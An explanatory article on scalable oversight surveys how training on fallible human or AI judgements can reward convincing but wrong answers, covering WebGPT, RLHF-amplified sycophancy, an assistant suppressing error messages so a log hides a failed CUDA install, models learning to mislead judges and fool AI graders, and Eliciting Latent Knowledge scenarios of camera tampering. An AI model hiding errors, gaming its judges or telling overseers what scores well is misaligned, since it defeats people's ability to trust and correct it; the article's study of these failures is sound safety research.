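# Evaluating AI answers that people cannot judge, and the problem of universality

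## What does it mean that people cannot judge an answer?

A question-answering system is an AI system that takes questions and returns answers in ordinary language. Developers train such systems largely on human input. People write good answers for the system to imitate, or they compare answers and the system learns to produce the kind they prefer. Both methods assume that somebody can recognise a good answer. For some questions nobody can, even after seeing the answer. Since about 2018, researchers have proposed ways to evaluate answers to these questions by combining many small human judgements. The problem of universality is whether enough of these judgements can add up to a sound evaluation of everything an AI system might have learned.

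### Where a training signal comes from

A training signal is the label, demonstration or score that tells a system how good its output was. Textbook machine learning mostly takes the signal as given and studies how to learn from it, but OpenAI's *Learning complex goals with iterated amplification* (2018) points out that the signal has to come from somewhere. A developer cannot train the system without a signal, and the wrong signal may teach it behaviour that nobody wanted.

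The cheapest source of feedback is an automatic check. A program can score a game of Go or test whether a list of numbers is in order, and repeat this millions of times without supervision. Most useful tasks have no such program, so developers rely on people. A person can demonstrate the task, for instance by writing a good answer, and training then makes the system more likely to produce similar text. A person can also compare two answers to the same question and pick the better one. Because people are slow and expensive, developers usually train a second model, the reward model, to predict those choices, and use it to score the many answers that no person will read.

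### Judging with the answer in hand

*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) argues that AI agents trained to copy demonstrations rarely get far past human level, because the demonstrator must already know how to behave nearly as well as possible. Its research programme rests on the assumption that, for many tasks, evaluating an outcome is easier than producing the right behaviour.

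Someone solving a Sudoku puzzle may have to try and abandon many candidates for the empty cells. Someone checking a finished grid only has to confirm that each of the nine rows, columns and boxes contains every digit exactly once, and that the printed clues are unchanged. A person who could never solve the puzzle can do this in a few minutes. If that person rewards an AI system for correct grids and rejects the rest, the system can become better at Sudoku than its judge. Judging an answer after seeing it is called hindsight evaluation, and people can sometimes do it for answers they could not have produced.

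The advantage is common, but nothing guarantees it. Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law*, lists tasks where it shrinks or turns around. Checking the sum of two 900-digit numbers is about as much work as adding them. Checking every fact in an essay can take longer than writing the essay, and anyone can propose a diet of bison and broccoli in one sentence, though finding out whether it is good for people would take years. Claims that something does not exist are awkward for another reason, which Cook (2024), in *Asymmetric generation / verification costs*, describes: a solution, once somebody finds it, is easy to check, whereas a failed search leaves open whether anyone looked hard enough. A judge who hears that a Sudoku has no solution has no grid to inspect. (Some problems do allow a short proof of impossibility, and then the judge can check that.)

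Leike and colleagues concede that yes-or-no questions are an exception, because a bare "yes" gives a judge no reasoning to check. They propose requiring an explanation, since evaluating an explanation is typically easier than producing one. This works only as long as the judge can follow the explanation. In the 80,000 Hours interview *Paul Christiano on how OpenAI is developing real solutions*, Christiano, then a researcher at OpenAI, described a case where the judge cannot. An AI system recommends a design for a particle accelerator and supports it with an argument about physics that no human can understand. The people in charge can approve the design and wait for the consequences, or they can refuse everything they don't understand and lose much of what the system could do for them.

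### Four classes of question

*Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) sorts tasks by whether a training signal could come from an algorithm, a human, or something "beyond human". The human group includes both tasks that people can perform and tasks that they can only judge, so splitting it gives four classes.

| What is possible | Example | Signal available |
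|---|---|---|
| A program can check the answer | What is the ascending order of these numbers? | Automatic check |
| A person can produce the answer | What does this photograph show? | Demonstration or comparison |
| A person can only recognise the answer | Which little-known person fits these six clues? | Comparison |
| A person can do neither | What transit system should this city build? | None that anyone can rely on |

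The question with six clues resembles those in BrowseComp, a test of web research that Wei also cites. Finding the answer may require reading hundreds of websites, but a person who already has a candidate name can look up whether it fits the clues.

The transit system is one of OpenAI's two examples from 2018 of a task that people can neither perform nor judge. The other is managing every detail of the security of a large computer network. A person may well be able to tell whether a single line in a log file looks suspicious but still be unable to judge whether the network is secure, because nobody can take in all the lines or all the ways in which an attack on the servers might combine with an attack on the routers. Waiting for results is a poor substitute for judging the answer itself. In an example from Christiano and colleagues, a person might judge an economic policy after seeing several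 years of growth figures, but that is far too slow for a system to learn from.

A question's class also depends on what the judge has at hand. Wei notes that a math competition problem becomes trivial to check for anyone with the answer key, and that good test cases do much the same for code. So the hard cases are those for which nobody can prepare a key. From here on, an unjudgeable question is one where careful people with ample time still cannot tell whether a proposed answer is right.

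### Why a judge fails

People fail to judge answers for several different reasons, and a remedy for one may do nothing for another.

Sometimes the judge lacks information. In a talk on delegating open-ended thinking, Andreas Stuhlmüller, the founder of the research organisation Ought, gives the example of Project Habakkuk, a British plan in the Second World War to build an aircraft carrier out of ice and wood pulp. One answer is that the plan could never have worked because the approach had fundamental problems. Another is that it would have worked if military commanders had not opposed it. Stuhlmüller observes that the two sound about equally plausible to someone who has not read about the project. Reading the right article for an hour would be enough to decide between them.

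A judge may instead lack time. Ten minutes is not enough to check an essay that needs a day, but the essay is not strictly unjudgeable, because a judge with more time could check it. The diet and the economic policy are closer to strictly unjudgeable, because the evidence does not exist yet when the judge has to decide.

Missing expertise is harder to fix than either. Stuhlmüller's main example is a person who wears glasses and wonders whether to have laser eye surgery. One adviser says no because the risk of complications outweighs the benefit, and another says yes because the operation will pay for itself over ten years. The patient could read the clinical trials and still not know how much weight to give them. Stuhlmüller adds that examining the advisers' reasoning does not easily solve the problem, since people ask experts because they know things the patient does not.

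Even an expert may be unable to follow an answer if its reasoning is too long to keep in mind. Each step may look fine, but a judge who reads two parts days apart can miss an error in how they connect. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* adds that human judges have limited reasoning ability and a variety of biases, so the way a question is asked can be expected to affect the quality of their answers.

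Sometimes people cannot judge an answer because there is no agreed standard of correctness. A great board game should be fun, and perhaps it should bring people together, but people would have to agree on what that means before anyone could score a design. More documents, more hours and better experts do not remove this difficulty. Wei puts agreement about what counts as a good solution first among the conditions that make a task easy to train for.

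A transit plan has all of these problems at once, which makes it a bad subject for an experiment. Another obstacle is that when humans cannot evaluate the answers, researchers have no correct labels against which to score a method, as *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023) mentions in a footnote. They therefore run stand-in experiments, in which the experimenters have the answers and keep them from the judge. Ought did this with Project Habakkuk, using judges who had not read the article. Missing information is the handicap these experiments can imitate most directly, because withholding a document is easy. But a method's success with a judge who lacks an article is weaker evidence that it would work with a judge who has every document and cannot follow the argument.

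### Both human signals in one system: WebGPT

OpenAI's WebGPT, from 2021, is old for this field, but its developers documented both human signals unusually well. In *WebGPT*, Nakano, Hilton and colleagues gave the language model GPT-3 a text-only web browser. The model could search, follow links, scroll, and quote passages from the pages it visited. When it stopped browsing, it wrote an answer from its quotations. Nearly all the questions came from "Explain Like I'm Five", a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations.

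Imitation came first. Contractors used the same browser to answer questions, at about 15 minutes each, and the model learned from roughly 6,000 of these demonstrations to issue the commands that a person would issue. The contractors then made about 21,500 comparisons between pairs of answers, at about ten minutes each, and the developers trained a reward model on most of these. The reward model gives each answer a score r, which the developers scaled so that the difference between two scores yields the chance that a person prefers answer A to answer B:

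P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

If two answers have equal scores, a contractor is predicted to be equally likely to prefer either one, and a one-point lead raises the higher-scoring answer's chance to about 73%. The best version of WebGPT wrote 64 answers to each question and returned the one with the highest score. The formula has no term for accuracy, so accuracy affects the score only to the extent that the contractors noticed it and cared about it.

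To help contractors notice errors, the developers required answers to include references. Contractors did no research of their own. They marked whether each claim was supported by a reliable source or was common knowledge, so in practice they judged whether the passage supported the claim rather than whether the claim was true. Judging support is easier, which makes verdicts faster and more consistent, though two contractors still agreed on only 73% of comparisons.

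Contractors preferred the best model's answers to the human demonstrators' answers 56% of the time, counting ties as half. Imitation alone would not be expected to exceed 50%, so Nakano and colleagues attribute the result to training on comparisons, though they allow that imitation might also have achieved it if the model was more consistent than the demonstrators. By the same measure, the model's answers were preferred to the highest-voted Reddit answers 69% of the time. For that test, the researchers removed the references, which Reddit answers seldom have, and gave much shorter instructions to newly hired contractors.

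Both numbers measure how often contractors preferred WebGPT's answers, not how often those answers were right, and a contractor can prefer one false answer to another. In the comparison with the demonstrators, contractors judged whether the references supported the claims. Nakano and colleagues acknowledge that this encourages a model to pick references that look convincing even when they misrepresent the evidence as a whole. In the Reddit comparison, contractors were told to look up claims they were unsure of, but the developers considered accuracy hard to assess without references, even with a search engine, because it often takes expertise. Contractors also struggled to spot subtle fabrications, so the team never directly tested its belief that WebGPT produced fewer of them than GPT-3. On TruthfulQA, a set of short questions that invite common misconceptions, 75% of WebGPT's answers were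 true and 54% were both true and informative, which was below human performance. These figures do measure truth, but the questions were deliberately tricky, so the figures don't show how accurate WebGPT was on the Reddit questions.

### How laboratories combine the signals now

Later systems draw on more sources. OpenAI's *Deep research System Card* (2025) describes the training of deep research, a browsing system that writes long reports. The developers used reinforcement learning, in which a system tries things and receives scores. Some tasks had known answers, while open-ended tasks came with rubrics, which are lists of criteria for a good response. Another AI model graded the responses against the known answers or the rubrics.

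This mixture has since become a standard way to describe the field. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) divides the rewards for language models into human feedback, automatic verification (mostly in mathematics and coding) and rubrics that an AI judge applies criterion by criterion. According to *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026), models of human preference apply almost anywhere but can be opaque, while automatic checks are reliable but need outcomes that a program can test. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of rubrics, describes work in which verifiable rewards and rubrics together did better than either alone.

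Rubrics allow training on questions whose answers no program can check, but the result depends heavily on the quality of the AI judge. A rubric for the transit plan could require a forecast of passenger numbers, a budget and a comparison with buses. People still cannot judge whether the forecast is good, and now they also need a reason to trust the AI judge's opinion of it.

### The question that universality poses

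Suppose a model has learned from decades of records that a proposed rail line will attract too few passengers, but recommends the line anyway. No single person could catch the fault. But an evaluator can be a procedure in which many people each make a small decision with help from AI systems, and rules combine those decisions. One way to build such a procedure is amplification, which splits a hard question into easier ones and delegates them. Could such a procedure uncover what the model has learned about the rail line, and rate the recommendation lower as a result?

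Universality is the claim that an evaluator relying on human judgement could judge an answer on any subject, given resources comparable to those used to produce it. The resources must be comparable because a large enough computation could exceed what any fixed group of people can check. Even with this condition, the claim is doubtful, because there may be ways of reasoning that reliably give correct answers but that no arrangement of people, however large or patient, could understand well enough to check.

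## What does training on human judgements reward when the judges cannot tell?

Whether such an elaborate evaluator is worth building depends on how badly the ordinary signals perform without it. In the rail line example, the model has learned from old records that too few passengers will use the line, but the planners who write or judge the answers do not know this.

### Imitation and comparison

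If most of the planners would forecast a busy line, a model trained to imitate them will too. The demonstrations don't reward the model for using what it learned from the records, and an answer that used that knowledge would count as a poor imitation.

If the developers train the model on planners' comparisons of forecasts, it learns to write forecasts that planners prefer, and they may prefer a confident wrong forecast to a tentative correct one.

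The formula that linked WebGPT's scores to its contractors' choices is known as the Bradley-Terry model and dates from 1952. It converts a difference in reward into the chance that a judge prefers one answer to the other, and fitting a reward model means running it backwards. If judges choose answer a over answer b in a share p of comparisons, the reward difference that best explains their choices is

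r_a − r_b = ln(p / (1 − p))

Suppose judges prefer a persuasive wrong answer to the correct one 70% of the time. The learned reward is then higher for the wrong answer by ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85. With 100 comparisons, the 95% confidence interval for that difference runs from roughly 0.45 to 1.3. With 10,000 comparisons it narrows to between 0.80 and 0.89, so the extra data makes the developers more certain of a number that has the wrong sign.

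Optimisation then enlarges the effect. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analyse this for sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a user's false belief. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, trains a system against a reward learned from people's choices. In the standard set-up, the system maximises this reward minus a penalty for drifting from its original behaviour. The ideal solution multiplies the original probability of each answer by e^(βr), where r is the answer's reward and β is how hard the developers optimise, then rescales the results to add up to one.

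If the model originally gave the wrong answer 10% of the time and the correct one 90%, the reward gap of 0.85 raises the wrong answer's share to about 21% with β = 1 and to 88% with β = 5. In the second case, the model gives the correct answer only 12% of the time, even though three judges in ten preferred it.

Shapira and colleagues prove a general version of this. Training increases a trait exactly when the trait is positively correlated with e^(βr) among the answers that the original system would give. Because of the exponential, a few sycophantic answers with very high rewards can be enough to increase sycophancy, even if sycophantic answers score worse on average. They also derive a correction, a penalty on agreeing with the user. This requires a bias that somebody has already identified and can measure, so it doesn't help when nobody knows how the judges go wrong.

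### Errors that more judges do not remove

Random mistakes are relatively harmless. Suppose judges choose the correct answer 90% of the time when they are attentive, but are tired and pick at random in one comparison out of five. The correct answer then wins 82% of the time, and its reward advantage shrinks from about 2.2 to 1.5, but it still gets the higher reward. Developers can compensate for the weaker signal by collecting more comparisons. If the judges guess every time, the reward difference is zero and the system learns nothing from their comparisons.

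Systematic error pushes many judges in the same direction, so collecting more judgements cannot cancel it. Taking a majority vote can make the error more likely. If each of three judges independently prefers the persuasive wrong answer with probability 70%, the majority prefers it with probability 78%. Judges also agree when the same thing has fooled them, so their agreement is weak evidence that they are right.

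### Judges who see only part of the work

One common source of systematic error is that the system sees more than the judge does. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote et al., 2024) studies this case mathematically. It assumes an idealised judge who makes unlimited comparisons and always chooses as the Bradley-Terry model predicts, given what he or she believes happened.

In their simplest example, an AI assistant has to install two pieces of software, a graphics driver and a toolkit called CUDA, and the judge sees only the log. In both runs, the driver installs and CUDA fails. In one run, the log shows the error. In the other, the assistant has added an instruction that suppresses error messages, so the log shows only the successful driver. The judge counts the driver as +1 and the visible failure as −5, which gives the honest run −4 and the other run +1. By the Bradley-Terry formula,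 a gap of five points means the judge prefers the run with the hidden error about 99% of the time, so training on those choices teaches the assistant to hide its errors.

Lang and colleagues call this deceptive inflation. To define it, they compare the actual value of what a system did with the value the judge would estimate from the visible part. The overestimation error is how much too high the estimate is, and the underestimation error is how much too low it is. A system shows deceptive inflation if it has a higher average overestimation error than a truly best system and also looks better to the judge than that system does. The definition does not require an intention to deceive.

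A more suspicious judge would notice that the log never mentions CUDA. If the judge thinks a hidden failure likely enough, the assistant no longer benefits from hiding errors. But suspicion can also make the assistant worse. In a second example, the assistant has to install Python and NumPy, a package that by default prints nothing when it installs successfully. A suspicious judge takes the lack of output to mean that the assistant skipped the job, so the assistant learns to print a long log, which the user dislikes. Lang and colleagues call this overjustification: the system has a lower average underestimation error than a truly best system, but it performs worse because it gives up something of value to make a good impression.

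The paper's main theorem holds at least when what happened fully determines what the judge sees. If one system looks best to the judge but is not, and another is best but does not look it, the first must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both relative to the second. The theorem also extends to direct preference optimisation, a popular method that trains on comparisons without a separate reward model. It does not predict how large the loss will be in a real system, and the worked examples are tiny.

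### Correcting for what the judge believes

Developers who knew what the judge believed could interpret the feedback differently. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) describes an early experiment in which people watched videos of a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp a ball. Sometimes the hand was only in front of the ball, and people approved because they thought it had grasped it. A developer who knew about the illusion could count that approval in favour of grasping, and the robot would learn to grasp.

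To generalise this, Lang and Forré describe behaviour by its features, such as whether a piece of code has a security hole. Each behaviour needs two descriptions, one with the features it really has and one with the features the judge believes it has. The judge's score is the sum of the believed features, each multiplied by how much the judge values it. With enough scores, the developers can work out those values and apply them to the real features to get the score the judge would have given without the mistake.

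This works only if the judge's beliefs are varied enough to determine the true scores, a condition that Lang and Forré call completeness. In one of their examples, an evaluator scores four code samples and misses a security hole in one. Because the evaluator never believes that any sample has a hole, the scores contain no information about how bad a hole is. A reward that favours holes fits the scores as well as one that punishes them. Adding a fifth sample with a hole that the evaluator does notice solves the problem. Suppose the evaluator gives +1 to valid code and −9 to similar code with a visible hole. Then a hole must be worth −10, and the corrected score of the earlier sample drops from +1 to −9, even though the evaluator still has not noticed the hole in it.

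In practice nobody can list every feature that a person pays attention to, so Lang and Forré allow a substitute model of the judge's beliefs, provided it covers the true one, meaning it can reproduce every combination of true scores and judge's scores that the true one can. If the substitute is also complete, it gives the same answer as the true model. They suggest building it from a capable language model and using that model's internal representations as the features. A second version of the language model would stand in for the judge's beliefs. It could be an earlier, weaker copy, or the same model instructed to think like a typical human evaluator. They describe this imitation of human beliefs as the most speculative part of the plan and have not tested it.

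The closest thing to a test is an experiment by Lang and colleagues on the two software installation examples. They simulated the judge and knew its beliefs exactly. Ordinary training failed in all four settings they tried. Training that accounted for the judge's beliefs found the best behaviour in three, but the researchers attributed one of those successes to luck because the feedback did not determine which behaviour was best.

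Completeness is the harder requirement for unjudgeable questions. To meet it, people generally have to recognise every relevant kind of fault at least some of the time, although prior knowledge about the judge's values can fill some gaps. Planners may well be able to recognise a bad forecast for a line that opened twenty years ago, and the developers could try to transfer what they learn there to a line that does not exist yet. But if people never recognise a kind of fault, the developers cannot work out from the feedback how bad it is.

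### Measuring the effect on people

The theory predicts that training on fallible judgements can make a system more convincing without making it more correct. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested this on people, using two tasks for which the experimenters knew the answers. The models were small and are now long out of date, but the experiment is still a clear example of the problem.

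For the reading task, 35 people hired online saw a passage of about 5,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), a question, two possible answers, and a model's choice with an argument for it. They had three minutes to decide which answer was right. For the programming task, ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and could run it on their own test cases. Before RLHF, the reading model had learned to imitate human answers and arguments, and the programming model had learned to imitate correct programs. Each group judged its model's outputs from before and after RLHF, without knowing which were which.

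The reading model went through RLHF twice, once with a reward model trained on people's judgements of similar arguments, and once with another trained on data from Chatbot Arena, a website where users choose between two models' answers. There were too few human judgements to train a reward model for programming. Because people in a pilot study had mostly run a couple of simple tests, Wen and colleagues instead rewarded programs that passed the two easiest tests.

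| Task and reward | Rise in approval (percentage points) | Judges' error rate, before and after RLHF | Wrong outputs that judges accepted, before and after RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, similar arguments | 6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena | 9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two easy tests | 14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The models' correctness barely changed. In the first row, the judges ended up doing worse than chance. They used the full three minutes for both models on the reading task and spent slightly longer on the programs written after RLHF, so they were not trying less hard. The imitating model had also made up evidence, but some of it was irrelevant or made no sense. Its arguments for wrong answers were often inconsistent, and one began by defending one answer and ended by defending the other. After RLHF, the arguments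 were more consistent, including those for wrong answers.

When Wen and colleagues trained the models on the true answers instead, correctness improved and the models misled people far less often, which suggests that the flawed reward was the cause.

People could judge these questions given enough time, since the correct answers to the reading questions came from people who had no time limit. With a few hours instead of three minutes, the judges would probably have caught many of the errors. The experiment shows what happens when judges are short of time, but it does not directly measure cases where more time would not help. It does show that ordinary training can produce errors that are harder to catch, even when nobody is trying to build a misleading system.

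Later work supports this. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) compares a model before and after RLHF and counts four kinds of misleading language: empty rhetoric, weasel words, unverified claims and paltering (true statements that create a false impression). After training, evaluators gave more than 80% of responses the top rating. All four kinds also became substantially more common on a benchmark called Marketplace. Shapira and colleagues found that a reward gap in favour of agreement was common in their experiments and shifted behaviour in every configuration they tried.

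### Do AI judges do better?

An AI judge does not get tired and can read more in three minutes than any person. The best evidence for using one comes from Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. RLAIF is the same kind of training, with feedback from an AI system instead of people. The researchers trained a version of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash on competition-style mathematics problems, with the smaller Flash Lite as the judge. The judge read each solution and decided, without an answer key, whether the final answer was correct.

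The judge itself solved 66.7% of new problems of this kind. The system it was training started slightly below that level and peaked at 72.6%, not far short of the 77.3% achieved by training with an automatic answer checker. So a weak judge can train a system to do better than the judge, without anyone supplying the answers.

After the peak, accuracy fell while the reward went on rising. The system was learning to write wrong solutions that the judge accepted. Kenton and colleagues had the judge consider each solution eight times and averaged the verdicts. This smooths out random error, but it leaves systematic error untouched. A still weaker judge gave way faster. (Adding a second player that criticises the solution, as in debate, kept accuracy near its peak for much longer.)

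With an answer key, developers could stop training at the peak. On an unjudgeable question, they would see only the rising reward and could not tell that the peak had passed. Mathematics is also a relatively easy subject for such a judge, because a solution sets out its steps, which the judge can often check.

A judge that reasons before giving a score might be harder to fool. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, using general instructions that have no checkable answer. They treated the scores of a large model, gpt-oss-120b, as correct and trained smaller judges to reproduce them. Some of these judges gave a score immediately, and others reasoned first. Systems trained by the non-reasoning judges got ever higher scores from those judges but eventually got lower scores from the large model. Systems trained by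 the reasoning judges scored very well with the large model too.

When the researchers read the outputs behind this apparent success, they found that the systems had learned to write responses that fool AI judges, including the large model that was supposed to represent the truth. One small system, trained from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, beat Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash about 90% of the time on a creative writing benchmark judged by another AI model, GPT-4.1. Liu and colleagues had expected some trickery and had added a rule against it to the large model's instructions, but this was not enough. They discovered the problem because people could see that the responses were bad, which might not have been possible with a transit plan.

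Written rubrics make a judge's task more definite and may stop the judge from overlooking something that somebody anticipated. In the same study, the large model wrote rubrics for the quick judges, but the systems that these judges trained still failed to do well by the large model's standards. This is one experiment with one kind of rubric, so it does not show that rubrics are useless. A more basic difficulty is that someone has to decide what goes into the rubric, and the system loses no marks for a fault that the rubric leaves out. For example, planners who do not know that forecasts for a certain type of line are usually too high will not write a criterion that corrects for this.

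AI judges may also have learned the same mistakes as the system. If both were trained on the same optimistic planning documents, the judge is likely to approve the forecast of a busy line. Suppose the judge and the system are each wrong on 10% of questions. If their errors are independent, both are wrong on only 1% of questions, but if their errors coincide, both are wrong on 10% and the judge may accept all of the system's mistakes.

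Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measure this overlap. They build on an earlier measure called error consistency:

k = (c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp)

Here c_obs is the share of questions on which two models are both right or both wrong, and c_exp is the share expected by chance. Two independent models that are each 90% accurate would match on 82% of questions. If they match on 91%, k is 0.5, halfway between independence and complete overlap. Goel and colleagues' measure also counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement and accounts for each model's confidence.

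They then had nine AI judges mark answers from dozens of models, again without an answer key. One judge, the largest of three Qwen models, rated a small Qwen model as 71% correct and a much larger Llama model as 67% correct. On multiple-choice versions of the questions, the small model had scored 41% and the larger one 51%. Every judge tended to give higher marks to models whose errors resembled its own, including models from other families, even after the researchers allowed for differences in accuracy.

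Among 130 models, the more capable ones made more similar mistakes. This is a correlation, and Goel and colleagues say they have not established a cause. The models are also well over a year old, so the trend may have changed. If it has continued, a developer who replaces one strong AI judge with several will gain less than if the judges' mistakes were unrelated, because the judges will tend to miss the same errors.

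## Can honesty on questions people can judge carry over to questions they cannot?

If judges reward convincing mistakes on some questions, developers could leave those questions out of training. They would train the system only where people can judge its answers, such as forecasts for old rail lines, and hope it also learns to answer honestly about planned lines.

Models sometimes apply what they learn from one kind of question to another. *Introduction to inaccessible information* mentions testing a long-term hurricane forecast by extrapolating from a short-term weather forecaster that people trust. It is harder to tell whether honesty carries over too, because nobody can check the answers to the questions it would have to carry over to.

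### What Alice says and what she thinks

In 2020, Christiano described the difficulty as one of inaccessible information, meaning knowledge that a model has but that no available training signal reliably makes it report. Suppose a model predicts what Alice will say next. Developers can train it by comparing each prediction with what she then says. To predict her well, the model may build a detailed picture of what she is thinking. But the developers have no record of her thoughts, so they can't train the model to report that picture in the same way.

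Information counts as accessible if people can check it, or if a model trained on things people can check also turns out to report it correctly. *Reply to Paul Christiano on Inaccessible Information* lists Christiano's examples in pairs, including these:

| Accessible | Inaccessible |
|---|---|
| What will Alice say? | What is Alice thinking? |
| What is on my financial statement? | How much money do I really have? |
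| What do I see on my computer screen? | Is my computer compromised? |
| Will the machine break tomorrow? | Does this part have damage that is hard to observe? |
| Is this argument convincing? | Is this argument correct? |
| What will happen tomorrow? | What will happen in a year? |

The last pair is uncertain, since a model trained on short forecasts might also make good long ones.

Asking the model to explain itself does not solve the problem. The *Reply* imagines a world that has machine learning but not Newton's mechanics. Developers train a model on a few hundred days of planetary positions, and it predicts the positions accurately many days ahead. Then they ask it what makes the planets move. They can check its predictions against the sky, but they can score its explanation only on whether it is short and plausible. Training on that score teaches the model to write explanations that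 people find plausible, many of which could be false.

### Two policies that fit the same data

Christiano contrasts two policies, or rules for turning questions into answers, that a model might learn. An honest policy works out what the model's knowledge implies and puts it into words. A score-seeking policy, which Christiano calls the instrumental policy, replaces the question with another one: which answer will get the best score? If s(q, a) is the score that the developers would give to answer a on question q, the score-seeking policy returns

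answer(q) = the a with the highest s(q, a)

As long as the developers ask only questions they judge correctly, the true answer scores highest and the two policies behave identically. Suppose the training data covers 200 rail lines that have already opened. Both policies get all 200 right, and adding another thousand opened lines would not distinguish them. On the planned line, the honest policy forecasts few passengers, while the score-seeking policy forecasts the busy line that planners expect. If the training data includes some of the planners' systematic errors, the score-seeking policy has an advantage because it reproduces them.

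So something other than the data must determine which policy the model learns. The *Introduction* argues that if training favours rules with short descriptions, it may favour the score-seeking policy. A capable model can already predict what people will find convincing, and the score-seeking policy only has to use that ability. An honest policy probably needs extra machinery to translate the model's internal knowledge into words.

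The *Reply* concludes that developers have to look inside the model and understand how it produces its answers. Christiano agreed that even a crude understanding might be enough to tell the two policies apart, but he knew of no concrete proposal for reaching one that was good enough.

### The vault and the camera

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), published by the Alignment Research Center (ARC), is the best-known attempt to work out such a proposal. It describes the SmartVault, an imaginary building that protects a diamond and has too many sensors and moving parts for a person to operate, so an AI system operates it. The system's main component is a predictor, which takes in video from a camera and a possible sequence of actions and predicts what the camera will show afterwards. The system searches through many sequences and carries out the one whose predicted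 video looks best to people.

Some of those sequences keep the diamond safe, but others might replace it with a fake or tamper with the camera, and the predicted video would look just as good. To predict that video correctly, the predictor must account for the tampering, so in some sense it contains the information that the diamond is gone.

The developers therefore add a reporter, which reads the predictor's internal state and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" They train the reporter on scenarios in which a weak AI runs the vault and any tampering is obvious, so people can label the answers with confidence.

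Christiano and colleagues analyse what the reporter might learn by assuming that the predictor and the person both reason with a Bayes net, a network of variables in which each variable's probabilities depend on the variables that point to it. The predictor's network might have a variable for every point in space, recording what is there. The person's network might have a single variable for the diamond's location, with values such as "inside the vault" and "inside a robber's pack".

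One possible reporter, the direct translator, searches the predictor's points for the diamond, converts the location into the person's terms and answers accordingly. Another, the human simulator, uses the predicted video and the actions to predict what a person who saw them would believe. When a thief leaves a convincing fake, the direct translator answers "No" and the human simulator answers "Yes". The two reporters are again the honest policy and the score-seeking policy, and they give the same answers in the training scenarios.

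Christiano and colleagues then look for a training method that would reliably produce the direct translator. They treat this as a game in which a builder proposes a method and a breaker describes a situation where it would fail. They reject a method if it has even one plausible failure, however rare, because they want a method that works whatever future systems are like. A counterexample therefore shows that a method can fail, but not that it usually would.

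### Penalising complicated reporters

One of the proposed remedies is to penalise complexity. The human simulator has to contain a complete model of how a person reasons, including how all the person's concepts relate to each other. The direct translator only needs to locate each concept in the predictor's network. The builder therefore trains the reporter to minimise

error on the answers + λ × complexity of the reporter

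where λ sets the size of the penalty. Both reporters answer every training question correctly, so the first term is zero for both and the simpler one wins. To take some invented numbers, if the human simulator needs 100 units of description and the direct translator needs 20, training selects the translator.

The breaker now makes the predictor larger and further removed from everyday concepts. Christiano and colleagues imagine four layers between the person's view of the room and the predictor's: rigid bodies, molecules, atoms and fields. Suppose each layer adds 25 units to the translation. The direct translator now needs 120 units, while the human simulator still needs 100, because the person reasons as before and the simulator requires only the predicted video. The same penalty now wrongly selects the simulator. A larger λ does not help, because it multiplies both numbers. Restricting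 the reporter to one narrow question shortens the translation, but with a large enough predictor it could still be longer than the simulator.

Christiano and colleagues concede that this example is not particularly realistic and that the physical world is only finitely complex. But they expect other mismatches between human and machine concepts to have a similar effect, and they note that the inner workings of existing models already look complicated. They see more promise in penalising the reporter's computing time, because a direct translator can reuse work that the predictor has already done. They found a counterexample to that idea too, though a weaker one.

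Other remedies aim to improve the human labels. AI assistants could help people understand the vault, for instance through amplification or debate, so that they notice tampering they would have missed alone. Even if this worked as well as hoped, the reporter could learn to simulate the assisted person and so miss any tampering that depended on something that person did not understand. This gap would close if assisted people could learn everything the predictor has learned using comparable resources, which is essentially what universality requires. Christiano and colleagues doubt that they always could, because some kinds of knowledge may take fewer resources to acquire by training a network than by any process of explanation that people can follow.

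### What the prize contest found

In early 2022, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) offered prizes for better methods. It received 197 proposals and awarded 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000, plus 24 honourable mentions, for a total of $274,000, according to its *ELK prize results*. To win, a proposal had to overcome every counterexample ARC had already listed, but it did not have to solve the problem. ARC published a counterexample to each of the main families of winning proposals.

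One of these ideas was to penalise reporters whose answers change suddenly when events barely change. For example, a robber might raise a screen in front of the camera that shows a film of the room with the diamond in it. People watching the video will notice if the screen takes a second to go up, but not if it goes up between two frames. Across a series of robberies with faster and faster screens, the events in the room barely change, but the human simulator's answer switches from "stolen" to "safe" once the screen becomes too fast to see. ARC objects that the direct translator might make sudden jumps too, because the predictor might store its knowledge as something like sentences, where inserting the word "not" is a tiny change that reverses the meaning.

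ARC found that most entries explored approaches it had already considered, so the contest neither solved the worst-case problem nor showed that it was impossible. When the original report came out, Christiano thought there was perhaps a 50% chance that a worst-case solution exists.

### Is honesty easier to learn?

A method can fail in the worst case and still work on the systems people build. Christiano and colleagues find it plausible at first sight that training on easy scenarios would produce an honest reporter, because the predictor already understands what is going on and translating that understanding may be the most natural way to answer questions. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* makes a similar argument about language models. A model that can write complicated code should also know whether the code does what the user asked, so training only has to bring that knowledge out. The paper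 also cites Wentworth's hypothesis that neural networks tend to develop "natural abstractions", which would be easier to elicit. If the model's concept of a busy railway is close to the planners', an honest answer needs little translation.

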